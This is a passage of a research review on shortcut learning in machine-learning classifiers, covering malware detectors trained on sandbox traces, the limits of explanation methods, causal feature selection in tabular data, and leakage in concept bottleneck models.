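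The distinction between core and superficial behaviour is also debatable. Qu and colleagues call delayed execution superficial because many kinds of malware use it. It therefore does little to distinguish a trojan from a coin miner, but it could still help distinguish malware from benign software. Hooks are not specific to trojans either. Keyloggers can use them to record what a person types, and Microsoft lists hook procedures among ordinary examples of callbacks. A common behaviour is a shortcut only if it stops predicting the label when the classifier is in use, and the attention example does not test that.

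### Limits of explanations

A position with a large attention weight can have no effect on the final label if later layers don't use what it contributes. The researchers could have tested whether the trojan's highlighted calls mattered by deleting them and checking whether the label changed.

SHAP values are closer to what is needed because they estimate each word's effect on the output. However, Qu and colleagues added up the absolute values for each word, which favours frequent words. In an invented example, a word that appears 500 times with a value of 0.001 each time would score 0.5 and rank above a word that appears once but changes the probability of a label by 0.3. This may be one reason common words such as "dll" and "modulehandle" rank so highly. SHAP values also cannot show whether a cue will still work on other data.

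For the expert features, the researchers calculated correlations instead. These show that a feature varies with a class, but they don't show that the network uses it. The overall correlation of 0.512 for addresses is especially hard to interpret because the seven classes have no natural order. A single correlation across all of them would normally depend on how the researchers numbered them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, that even explanations designed to reveal shortcuts can fail to do so for image classifiers. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To create shortcuts, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They trained other classifiers without these shortcuts and compared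 the explanations for the two groups.

Some of the explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a picture seemed to matter. When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps usually highlighted a visible cue such as the tag, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also produced false alarms. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. With the simplest method on dog photographs, the average score was 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not.

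Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the classifiers that relied on a shortcut, and with the warning, only a method that tests for a concept named in advance did. Explanations could therefore help people confirm that a classifier relied on a visible cue, but only if they already suspected it.

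These experiments used only images and did not include attention weights or SHAP. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues (2021), who found that the success of such methods depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation when the user does not know the cue. Despite both findings, researchers still need to test a suspected cue directly.

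### Two recording environments

One possible shortcut is the machine on which each program ran. Bošanský and colleagues recorded the malware in Prague in July and August 2021, using 12 virtual machines on three computers. Qu and colleagues ran the benign programs and the additional keyloggers on their own server, and accessed the download sites for the benign programs in September 2024. They write that all collected files ran in the same CAPEv2 environment, but this seems to mean the files they collected themselves, and they do not say that they reran the Prague malware.

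If they did not, every benign record in the raw data came from one installation and every malicious record from another. A classifier could have separated the two by the version of Windows, the installed software or the version of the sandbox. It could also have used memory addresses. Sandboxes often restore a virtual machine from the same saved state before each run, which can leave system libraries at the same addresses every time. An address that differs between computers could then consistently indicate where a program ran.

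There is a hint of this in the SHAP lists. DisableUserModeCallbackFilter ranks highly for four types of malware recorded in Prague, but not for benign programs or for keyloggers, many of which may have come from the second installation. Different versions of Windows could produce this pattern if the operating system made the query. However, the name is also missing from the list for banking malware, which was recorded in Prague too, so the pattern only partly matches the split between installations.

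The environment cannot explain everything the classifiers learned. They also told apart several types of malware in the Prague recordings. On the supplemented data, they separated keyloggers from benign programs even when both came from the same installation. The environment could still have made the basic distinction between benign and malicious programs easier than it would be in practice. It is unclear whether it did, because Qu and colleagues do not describe the Windows version or the installed software on their virtual machines.

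### Tests of what a classifier relies on

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a cue by removing the cue, editing it without changing the behaviour, or recording the data under different conditions.

In their ablation study, Qu and colleagues removed inputs and measured the effect on performance. A drop in performance shows that the removed input contributed something the others could not replace. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because when two cues almost always occur together, such as "modulehandle" and "functionaddress", a network can switch to one when the other is missing. Removing a whole category also does not show which part of it mattered, or whether the useful part was a shortcut.

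Editing gives a more direct answer for a single cue. Adebayo and colleagues used it to confirm that their classifiers really did rely on the cues they had added. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the classifier had not assigned to the associated class j, and then added the cue:

spurious score = P(label is j after adding the cue | label was not j before)

They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as relying on none if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

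The same test would work for malware. Researchers could take 200 benign programs that never pause, add a short harmless delay to each and record them again. If the classifier now labels 180 of them "remote access trojan", the score is 0.9 and the classifier relies heavily on delays, whereas 10 such labels would give a score of 0.05. Running the test with both pipelines would show whether text-style features make a classifier more dependent on such signs. The researchers could also add the DisableUserModeCallbackFilter query to benign records and delete it from malicious ones.

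The difficulty is keeping the behaviour the same. Deleting a line from a record may leave a sequence that no real program would produce, and the classifier may react to that rather than to the missing line. Changing the program and running it again is safer. It is also feasible, since Qu and colleagues cite an attack by Rosenberg and colleagues that altered malware's API calls to evade detection without changing what the malware did.

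Changing the conditions can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The static classifier that Bošanský and colleagues trained lost about a third of its accuracy on newer samples. It recognised only 2.35% of the newer samples of Emotet, a family of banking malware, and misidentified more than half as another family, Trickbot. The classifier that also used records of behaviour recognised 86.54%, because Emotet's static properties had changed much more than its behaviour. The equivalent test for the sandbox question would be to run the same benign and malicious programs in both installations and count how many labels change.

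Qu and colleagues also tested on newer samples, but they kept other conditions as constant as they could. They balanced the malware families and checked that the proportions of names, strings, integers and addresses stayed similar from month to month. They state that they assumed identical distributions in training and testing and did not consider any loss of performance in real use. These choices are reasonable for comparing two encodings, but they remove much of the variation that would expose a shortcut.

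The two malware families that appeared only in the test set could have provided a harder test, but the researchers give no separate results for them. It is also unclear which families these were, because the researchers may have mixed up the names Lokibot and HarHar. They list far fewer Lokibot samples than Bošanský and colleagues do, but 4,091 HarHar samples instead of 655. Discarding reports cannot explain an increase, and 4,091 is close to Bošanský and colleagues' figure for Lokibot.

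## Do the findings hold when the malware or the machine it runs on changes?

Qu and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on sandbox records. Antivirus software on an endpoint (a real user's machine) has to classify programs by their behavior there, because running every new file in a sandbox first would take too long. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how well detectors work on endpoints. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors trained in a sandbox caught about 95% of malware there but at most about 17% on endpoints. Training on endpoint records instead raised detection on endpoints to about 49%.

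All three detectors in the study read the records as text, and none used expert-chosen features. It is therefore unknown whether such features would have worked better. Smaller studies compare expert-chosen and learned features under milder changes, with mixed results.

### From sandboxes to endpoints

The endpoint data came from an antivirus company, through an earlier study by Avllazagaj and colleagues. Between January and July 2018, the company recorded about one million traces (records of a program's actions) on Windows computers in over 100 countries. The traces came from about 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malware. The company's earlier filters, such as lists of known files, had failed to classify these programs as harmless or malicious, so users could run them.

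Kaya and colleagues also gathered traces of around 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones. To make the traces comparable, they kept only the types of action that all three sources recorded, such as creating files, processes and registry keys.

The three detectors follow published designs. One is adapted from MalDy and counts pairs of neighbouring words in a trace. The other two use the designs of Neurlux, which combines convolutional layers with attention, and Nebula, a Transformer. The table gives the percentage of malware each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

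| Trained on | Tested on | Word pairs | Neurlux design | Nebula design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sandbox | Same sandbox | 95.0 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Chinese sandbox | American sandbox | 70.4 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Chinese sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| American sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had so little endpoint malware that they used the test data to choose each detector's settings. When they chose the word-pair detector's settings using data from the Chinese sandbox, where they had also trained it, the detector caught only 11.2% of endpoint malware. Using data from the American sandbox instead raised this to 13.9%, and the researchers recommend choosing settings with a second sandbox in this way.

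### Harder programs

Part of the drop comes from harder than average programs, not from the change of machine. A detector on an endpoint only judges programs that earlier filters could not classify. To measure this effect, Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test set to match the endpoint test set. The word-pair detector's rate in its own sandbox fell from 93.2% to 63.2%.

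The mix of malware therefore accounts for 30 percentage points. That is most of the shortfall for the detector trained on endpoints, which caught 49.5%. The detector trained in the sandbox caught 16.7% on endpoints, which is another 46.5 points below 63.2%.

The machine may not explain all of the remainder, because the researchers adjusted only the malware, and the benign programs were also harder to classify. Microsoft published 7.8% of the benign programs in the endpoint test set, and almost all of these were updates to its antivirus program, Windows Defender. Like malware, these updates make sensitive changes to a computer. When they were the only benign programs in the test, the endpoint-trained detector's AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.626.

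The labels, which came from VirusTotal, were also less certain in the endpoint test set. There, 27.7% of the programs were borderline cases, flagged by at least one but fewer than 20 of VirusTotal's antivirus engines, compared with 15.9% in the sandbox test set. Many earlier studies discarded such cases. Discarding them here would have raised the endpoint-trained detector's rate from 49.5% to 66.9%.

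### Cues from the sandbox

The same program behaves differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues measured this with a distance based on file compression, which is near 0 for two almost identical traces and near 1 for two that share almost nothing. For the ransomware WannaCry, two traces from the Chinese sandbox were 0.16 apart on average, two from endpoints were 0.44 apart, and a sandbox trace and an endpoint trace were 0.67 apart. For the web browser Opera, the distances were 0.05, 0.69 and 0.70, in the same order.

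Because traces from one sandbox are so similar, a detector can learn details of the sandbox instead of the malware. In the Chinese sandbox, 9% of the programs left traces that mentioned Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, and all of them were malware. Most were file infectors, which attach their code to other programs, and the sandbox's operator had probably installed the browser. The browser never appeared in traces from the American sandbox, and on endpoints it appeared for 0.2% of programs, all of them benign. The researchers found over 100 such cues, including Spotify in the American sandbox.

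Bošanský and colleagues had also installed Spotify on the machines that produced the malware records for Qu and colleagues' study, so file infectors could have left the same cue in those records. Expert-chosen features might not remove it. A feature that records whether a program modifies other programs would work on any machine, but Qu and colleagues encoded file paths by comparing their spelling, so the encoding could still capture the name "Spotify".

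Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early to avoid analysis, which leaves a very short trace. Detectors trained in a sandbox therefore learned another shortcut, which was to give the shortest traces high scores. This worked in the sandbox, where short traces usually came from malware, but on endpoints short traces were no more likely to be malicious than others. About a fifth of the endpoint traces contained fewer than ten actions. On these, the detector caught 15% of the malware, compared with 20% on all traces.

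Kaya and colleagues also divided 30 malware families into nine that left shorter traces in the sandbox than on endpoints, and so were probably evading the sandbox, and 21 that did not. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8% of samples from the evasive families and 83.0% from the others, with about 2,900 samples in each group. On endpoints, it caught 20.4% of 49 evasive samples and 23.3% of 120 others, a gap of only one or two evasive samples. The evasive families were clearly no longer much easier to catch on endpoints, but they may not have been harder to catch than the others.

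Choosing features by hand would not necessarily prevent this shortcut either. In Qu and colleagues' expert pipeline, a program that stops early still produces a short sequence, and a network can learn to recognise short sequences.

### Invariant learning

If a detector relies on details of one machine, showing it the same program on two machines should help. Invariant learning does this by training a network to represent both traces in a similar way. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns a trace x into a list of numbers, enc(x), and the last part uses that list to classify the program. Kaya and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

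total loss = classification loss − α × average of cos(enc(x), enc(x′))

Here x and x′ are traces of the same program from different machines. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With α at 0.32, raising the average cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by 0.128. The network can raise the cosine by ignoring differences between the machines, such as an installed browser. If α is too large, the encoder may represent all programs alike, which makes them impossible to classify.

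For the sandbox-trained detector, the researchers used about 15,000 pairs of traces, one from each sandbox. For the endpoint-trained detector, they paired traces of a program from different users' computers. They combined invariant learning with other improvements, which produced much of the gain:

| Trained on | Original | After the other improvement | With invariant learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
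| Chinese sandbox | 16.7% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| Endpoints | 49.5% | 50.6% | 51.8% |

The sandbox-trained detector also improved when the mix of malware families in its training data was matched to the mix on endpoints. The endpoint-trained detector also improved when uncertain cases were given graded labels. For example, a program that ten antivirus engines had flagged received a label of 0.59 instead of 1.

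Invariant learning made the representations of traces from the two sandboxes more alike. As the researchers increased α, a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying the sandbox from the encoder's output fell from 94% to 74%. Detection improved only slightly, which suggests that removing the differences between two sandboxes does little to reduce the differences between sandboxes and users' computers.

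Kaya and colleagues also tried a detector that rejects unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them. With a threshold that rejected 5% of traces from its own sandbox, it rejected 31% of the endpoint malware and caught 20.2% of the rest. A stricter threshold raised the share caught to 25.6%, but the detector then rejected about two thirds of the endpoint malware.

### Comparisons of expert and learned features

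*Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) and *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) compared text-based detectors with detectors that depend more on expert choices. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave detectors knowledge from programming documentation. The studies differ in what they changed between training and testing.

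| Test | Machine | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Same | Newer, with constant proportions of families |
| Kaya and colleagues, sandbox to endpoints | Different | Newer and harder |
| Jindal and colleagues, cross-validation | Same | Same collection |
| Jindal and colleagues, second collection | Same | Different collection |
| Jindal and colleagues, second sandbox | Different | Same collection |
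| Trizna and colleagues, later samples | Same | Three months newer |
| Wei and colleagues | Same | One to four years newer |

None of them tests expert features on endpoints. Researchers could, because Kaya and colleagues offer to run other people's detectors on their endpoint traces. Qu and colleagues' classifiers would need to be adapted first, since these traces contain actions, such as creating a file, rather than full API calls. But someone could write an expert encoding for the file paths and registry keys.

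The clearest evidence on changing the machine comes from Neurlux, a detector that reads a whole sandbox report as text, using the 10,000 most common words. Jindal and colleagues trained it and several other detectors on reports for 42,000 programs, half of them malicious. They then tested the detectors on a second collection of about 27,500 programs, and on reports that another sandbox produced for the original programs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

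| Detector | Cross-validation | Second collection | Second sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurlux | 96.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Selected parts of the report | 98.0 | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| Counts of events | 93.5 | 77.8 | Not reported |
| Raw bytes | 91.4 | 69.8 | 62.7 |
| MalDy | 89.2 | 55 | 40 |

The detector that used selected parts of the report did best on familiar data but lost more accuracy than Neurlux under both changes. It is only partly an expert-feature system, because people chose the five parts, such as file operations and API calls, but a network then processed each part as text. Event counts, such as the number of registry reads, are closer to hand-built features. They did worse than Neurlux even on familiar data and lost more accuracy on the second collection.

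Some of the loss in the second sandbox came from differences in notation. For example, one sandbox writes the start of a registry key as "hkcu" and the other as "hkey_current_user". The two also represent API calls very differently, and a network that used only API calls fell from 86.5% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. An expert who noticed the differences could have converted both reports to the same notation before training.

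The choice between expert and learned features mattered less here than the choice among learned ones. The raw-byte detector often concentrated on file hashes (fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes) and library addresses, while Neurlux gave more weight to words such as the names of API functions. MalDy did worst, although Kaya and colleagues' adaptation of it did best of their three detectors on endpoints. Jindal and colleagues had to rebuild MalDy because they could not obtain its code.

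Trizna and colleagues tested Nebula on newer malware. They trained it on reports from January 2022 and tested it on reports from April. All the reports came from the same emulator, a program that imitates Windows. They compared Nebula with other classifiers, including the one by Zhang, Qi and Wang (2019), whose hashing formula Qu and colleagues adopted. Nebula reached an F1 of 91.4%, compared with 64.7% for the older classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Nebula detected 52.1% of the malware and the older classifier detected 21.5%.

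This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues' results, even for keyloggers, where expert features had helped most. With 7,817 keyloggers in the training data, the older classifier had an F1 of only 8% for that class, compared with 20% for Neurlux. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The older classifier received only API calls, while Nebula also received separate records of file, registry and network activity. Each system also trained for just five minutes per run, in which the older classifier processed half as many batches of data as Nebula and a seventh as many as Neurlux. Trizna and colleagues write that longer initial runs led to similar relative results, but do not give the figures.

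Nebula itself depends on expert choices. People decided which fields of the report it should read, and replaced details such as file hashes and exact IP addresses with general labels. The researchers compared versions with and without the field filters:

| Input | F1 on familiar data | F1 three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 98.8% | 75.0% |
| Selected fields | 98.5% | 91.4% |

Selecting fields looked slightly harmful on an ordinary test, but it raised F1 by 16 points on newer malware. Trizna and colleagues attribute the difference to values specific to a single run, such as hashes and the start addresses of memory segments, which the network had learned to rely on. This is good evidence that experts can reduce reliance on shortcuts by removing inputs, even if the network learns its own features from the rest.

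It did not remove every doubtful cue. For five of the seven types of malware, the ten most influential tokens included "0xcf0000". The researchers identify this token as the code for a window style, and harmless programs open windows of that style too.

Kaya and colleagues found a similar effect when the machine changed. They trained a word-pair detector with a larger vocabulary on fuller traces from the Chinese sandbox, which included actions such as file reads and loaded modules. Compared with training on the reduced traces, this raised detection in the same sandbox from 95.0% to 97.8% but lowered it in the American one from 60.7% to 53.4%. The reduced traces omitted these actions because the endpoint traces lacked them, not because an expert considered them misleading. The larger vocabulary may also explain part of the difference.

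### Knowledge about API functions

Malware writers often replace one API function with another that does the same job. Wei and colleagues examined two versions of Zbot, malware that adds itself to the list of programs Windows starts automatically. One version opened the registry with RegOpenKeyEx and the other with RegOpenKeyTransacted. A detector that treats function names as unrelated words has to learn each function separately.

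APIGraph, introduced by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers*, addresses the decline in Android malware detectors' performance over time. It uses the official documentation to build a graph of how functions are related, then groups functions with similar meanings. *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022) extended the tests to Windows, with five detectors and nearly 340,000 samples in all. APIGraph slowed the detectors' decline by 5.9% to 19.6% and reduced the number of new samples people had to label to keep them up to date by 33% to 96%.

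Wei and colleagues built MME, a larger system for Windows. Its graph covers about 40,000 API functions and links each to its parameters, the action it performs and functions that can replace it. Software extracted most of the links, but people wrote 85 sentence patterns to find the links that the documentation describes only in prose.

The system converts the graph into numbers with a method called TransE. It gives every item and every type of link a list of numbers, and adjusts them until

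function + link ≈ linked item

Both of Zbot's functions are variants of RegOpenKey. Suppose RegOpenKey has the numbers (3, 2) and the link "is a variant of" has (1, 0). Training then moves both functions' numbers towards (2, 2), so a detector that has learned one can partly recognise the other.

MME also encodes the file paths, registry keys and web addresses in each call, so that two paths in the same folder have similar encodings. It uses contrastive learning to train the network to represent malware from the same family similarly, and malicious and benign programs differently.

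The researchers trained detectors on programs from 2017 and tested them on programs from the next four years, always in the same sandbox. The table shows the percentage of malware that an LSTM missed.

| Version | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names only | 21.2 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 22.4 |
| With APIGraph | 15.8 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| With MME | 8.0 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 10.2 |

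The average false-positive rate was about 8% in all three versions. MME also reduced the number of labelled samples needed to keep the LSTM's F1 at 95% over the four years, from 12,238 to 6,833.

The added knowledge helped the detectors mostly in the first year and did not slow their later decline. All the detectors averaged an F1 above 97% on held-out programs from 2017, but the basic version missed far more of the malware from 2018 than the others did. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of missed malware rose by 5.4 percentage points for the basic version, 7.4 with APIGraph and 6.1 with MME.

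Documentation also accounts for only part of MME's advantage. When Wei and colleagues tested its components separately, the new encodings reduced the LSTM's average rate of missed malware by 5.7 points, and contrastive learning reduced it by 3.5. The encodings also included file paths and other parameters that the basic version never received. APIGraph is a better test of expert knowledge because it changes only how the detector represents function names. Its average improvement was 3.4 points.

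## When should limiting a classifier to chosen features reduce shortcuts?

Removing a feature from a classifier helps only if that feature would have become less reliable than the ones that remain. If it would have stayed useful, removing it reduces accuracy. This may be one reason the malware studies disagree, since the changes between training and testing differed greatly from study to study.

### The break-even point

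Suppose a malware detector has two yes-or-no features. The core feature, such as whether a program modifies other programs, predicts the right label 90% of the time in both training and use. The shortcut, such as the name of a browser installed in the sandbox, is right 98% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use. Half of the programs are malicious, and the two features' errors are independent.

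A linear classifier makes the fewest errors in training if it weights each feature by the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right:

core feature: log(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2

shortcut: log(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9

A free classifier can use both features, but it gives the shortcut more weight, so it always follows the shortcut when the two disagree. A restricted classifier can use only the core feature. The table shows how each would do on 1,000 programs.

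| | Training | In use, shortcut 50% right | In use, shortcut 93% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 882 | 450 | 837 |
| Only core feature right | 18 | 450 | 63 |
| Only shortcut right | 98 | 50 | 93 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 50 | 7 |
| Free classifier correct | 980 | 500 | 930 |
| Restricted classifier correct | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The restricted classifier is much more accurate than the unrestricted one if the shortcut becomes useless, but less accurate if the shortcut's accuracy only falls to 93%. The two classifiers are equally accurate if it falls to 90%, the accuracy of the core feature. In either case, the unrestricted classifier scores eight percentage points higher on new data that resembles the training data, so a developer cannot use that test to choose between them. Trizna and colleagues saw the same pattern when they limited their malware detector to selected fields.

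Developers rarely know how far a cue will weaken. If the shortcut's accuracy will either stay at 98% or fall to 50%, and p is the probability that it falls, the free classifier's expected accuracy is 98 − 48p percent. This equals the restricted classifier's 90% when p is one in six, so restriction gives higher expected accuracy when p is greater than that.

Whether restriction helps also depends on the quality of the core evidence. Suppose there is a second, independent core feature that is also right 90% of the time. The two core features have a combined weight of 4.4, which outweighs the shortcut when they agree. The free classifier then follows the shortcut only when they disagree, which happens for 18% of programs. It is right 98.6% of the time in training and 90% in use. A classifier restricted to the two core features has to guess when they disagree, so it is also right 90% of the time.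 Restriction therefore gains nothing, even though the shortcut is no better than guessing in use.

### Causal features in tabular data

One way to choose features is to keep only the causes of the outcome the classifier predicts. A classifier for diabetes might use people's education but ignore their health insurance, which some people buy because they have diabetes. Many researchers expect causal relationships to stay the same from one population to another. Theory supports their view under strict conditions. If the features include every direct cause, and the causes keep producing the outcome in the same way, a model based on those features has the lowest possible worst-case error, however much the features change.

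Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups, such as most regions of the United States, and tested them on those groups and on a new one, such as New England.

They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome.

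For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The causal sets were often very small:

| Task | New group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
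| Diabetes | Different race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, models that used all the features were the most accurate on the familiar groups and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with causal features did little more than give everyone the most common label.

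Accuracy usually fell in the new group, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less when the model used all the features than when it used only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave every patient the same label. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features were of little use alone, but adding them to the causal features always raised accuracy in the new group.

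The researchers may have misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check this. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the features. The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is clearly a cause of the result, so the exceptions do not favour causal features.

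Nastl and Hardt question how often the theory's conditions hold, not the theory itself. One reason they suggest for their results is that if two groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome, the best classifier for one group is also the best for the other. In terms of the malware example, the features the researchers removed were weaker in the new groups but still useful.

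Nastl and Hardt's results are weaker evidence about expert features in general, because they selected features for being causes, not for being reliable. Experts can also improve features without discarding information. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues (2019), who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Models mostly kept their accuracy if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The new system changed how the hospital recorded its patients, and the experts knew which records meant the same thing.

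### How large a shift has to be

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate a break-even point for an example with two causes and two symptoms, loosely based on skin cancer. X₁ and X₂ are the causes, Y is the outcome, and X₃ and X₄ are the symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

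Each noise term has a variance of 1. In the new population, both causes rise by t, and the first symptom rises by a further t for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The second symptom keeps the same relationship to the outcome. The table gives the mean squared error of models trained on the old population and used on the new one.

| Features | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
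| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2, after which it is better to leave out the unstable symptom. Using only the causes is never the best choice, because it discards the second symptom, which is an effect of the outcome but still reliable.

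Limiting a model to an incomplete list of causes can be worse than not selecting features at all. In this example, a model that uses only X₁ cannot detect the rise in X₂, so its error grows without limit as t increases. A standard method for finding causes would select that model if the training data came from two populations that differed only in X₁.

A few labelled examples from the new population can be enough to choose between the models. Kostin and colleagues prove that, once there are enough examples for the method to work at all, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors. They also prove that with far fewer examples, no method can reliably benefit from knowing the candidate models. At t = 3, the model with all four features has an error 0.83 higher than the model without the unstable symptom. At t = 1.3 the difference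 is only 0.02, so telling the two apart takes about forty times as many examples, but choosing the wrong model also adds only 0.02 to the error.

### Concept bottlenecks

The tabular datasets came with their features already measured, but photographs and text need a feature extractor. A concept bottleneck model learns this extractor, which estimates features that people have named, called concepts. A second part of the model then chooses a label using only those estimates. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

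To test whether the bottleneck reduced reliance on shortcuts, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so the robins might all be on grass. The table shows the percentage of birds that each model misidentified. The figures for ordinary photographs come from separately trained models.

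| Model | Ordinary photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Bottleneck, concepts trained first | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points on ordinary photographs and raised it by 13 to 15 when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues think it helped because many species share each attribute. Black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, so the background is a poor predictor of wing colour even though it identifies the species perfectly. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

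A later experiment supports the warning that a named feature can still be a shortcut. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) used photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background was a misleading cue. Some of the models' concepts described the bird and others the background. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised accuracy in the hardest groups of photographs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

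Accuracy also depended on when the researchers removed the background concepts. Deleting those concepts' weights from a finished model without retraining it made accuracy collapse for some groups, because the model had learned too little from the birds themselves.

### Leakage

A learned extractor may measure something other than the feature it is named after. Suppose that half of the core feature's measurements in the malware example secretly copy the shortcut. The restricted classifier's accuracy is then

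in training: (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%

in use: (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%

In an ordinary test, the leak looks like an improvement of four points, but in use it costs 20.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. There is a leak if the measured concept Ĉ has more information about the label Y than the true concept C has:

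I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the malware example, the true core feature gives 0.53 bits of information about the label in training, and the leaky measurement gives 0.67.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, had a model decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true answers were always "no", and a model that used only those answers would be right half the time. Their model was right 69% of the time because it received probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and those probabilities also reflected the digit's general shape. A nine, for example, may look more like a four than a zero does.

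The researchers trained the extractor before it had any information about odd and even numbers, so training the two parts together did not cause the leak. Giving the model spare capacity for missing concepts did not prevent leakage, and neither did making the concepts uncorrelated. Yes-or-no answers can also leak, because a modest number of them can together carry unintended information.

Leakage may be especially likely when experts leave out something important. In another test, the label depended on three independent facts, but Mahinpei and colleagues provided the bottleneck model with concepts for only two. A classifier given the true values of those two facts had an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two named concepts also contained information about the third fact.

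The bird models probably leaked too. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the attributes that a person had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for Koh and colleagues' models on ordinary photographs. The gap is large, although 37.5% is not a strict limit on accuracy without leakage, because the recorded attributes contain errors and omit fine detail.

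The training labels are part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, even if its tail or legs were out of view. A model can therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species and, in effect, looking up its attributes. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a model to small patches of the photograph for each attribute, the accuracy of predicting species from its scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the bird's head to predict attributes of its wings, body and tail.

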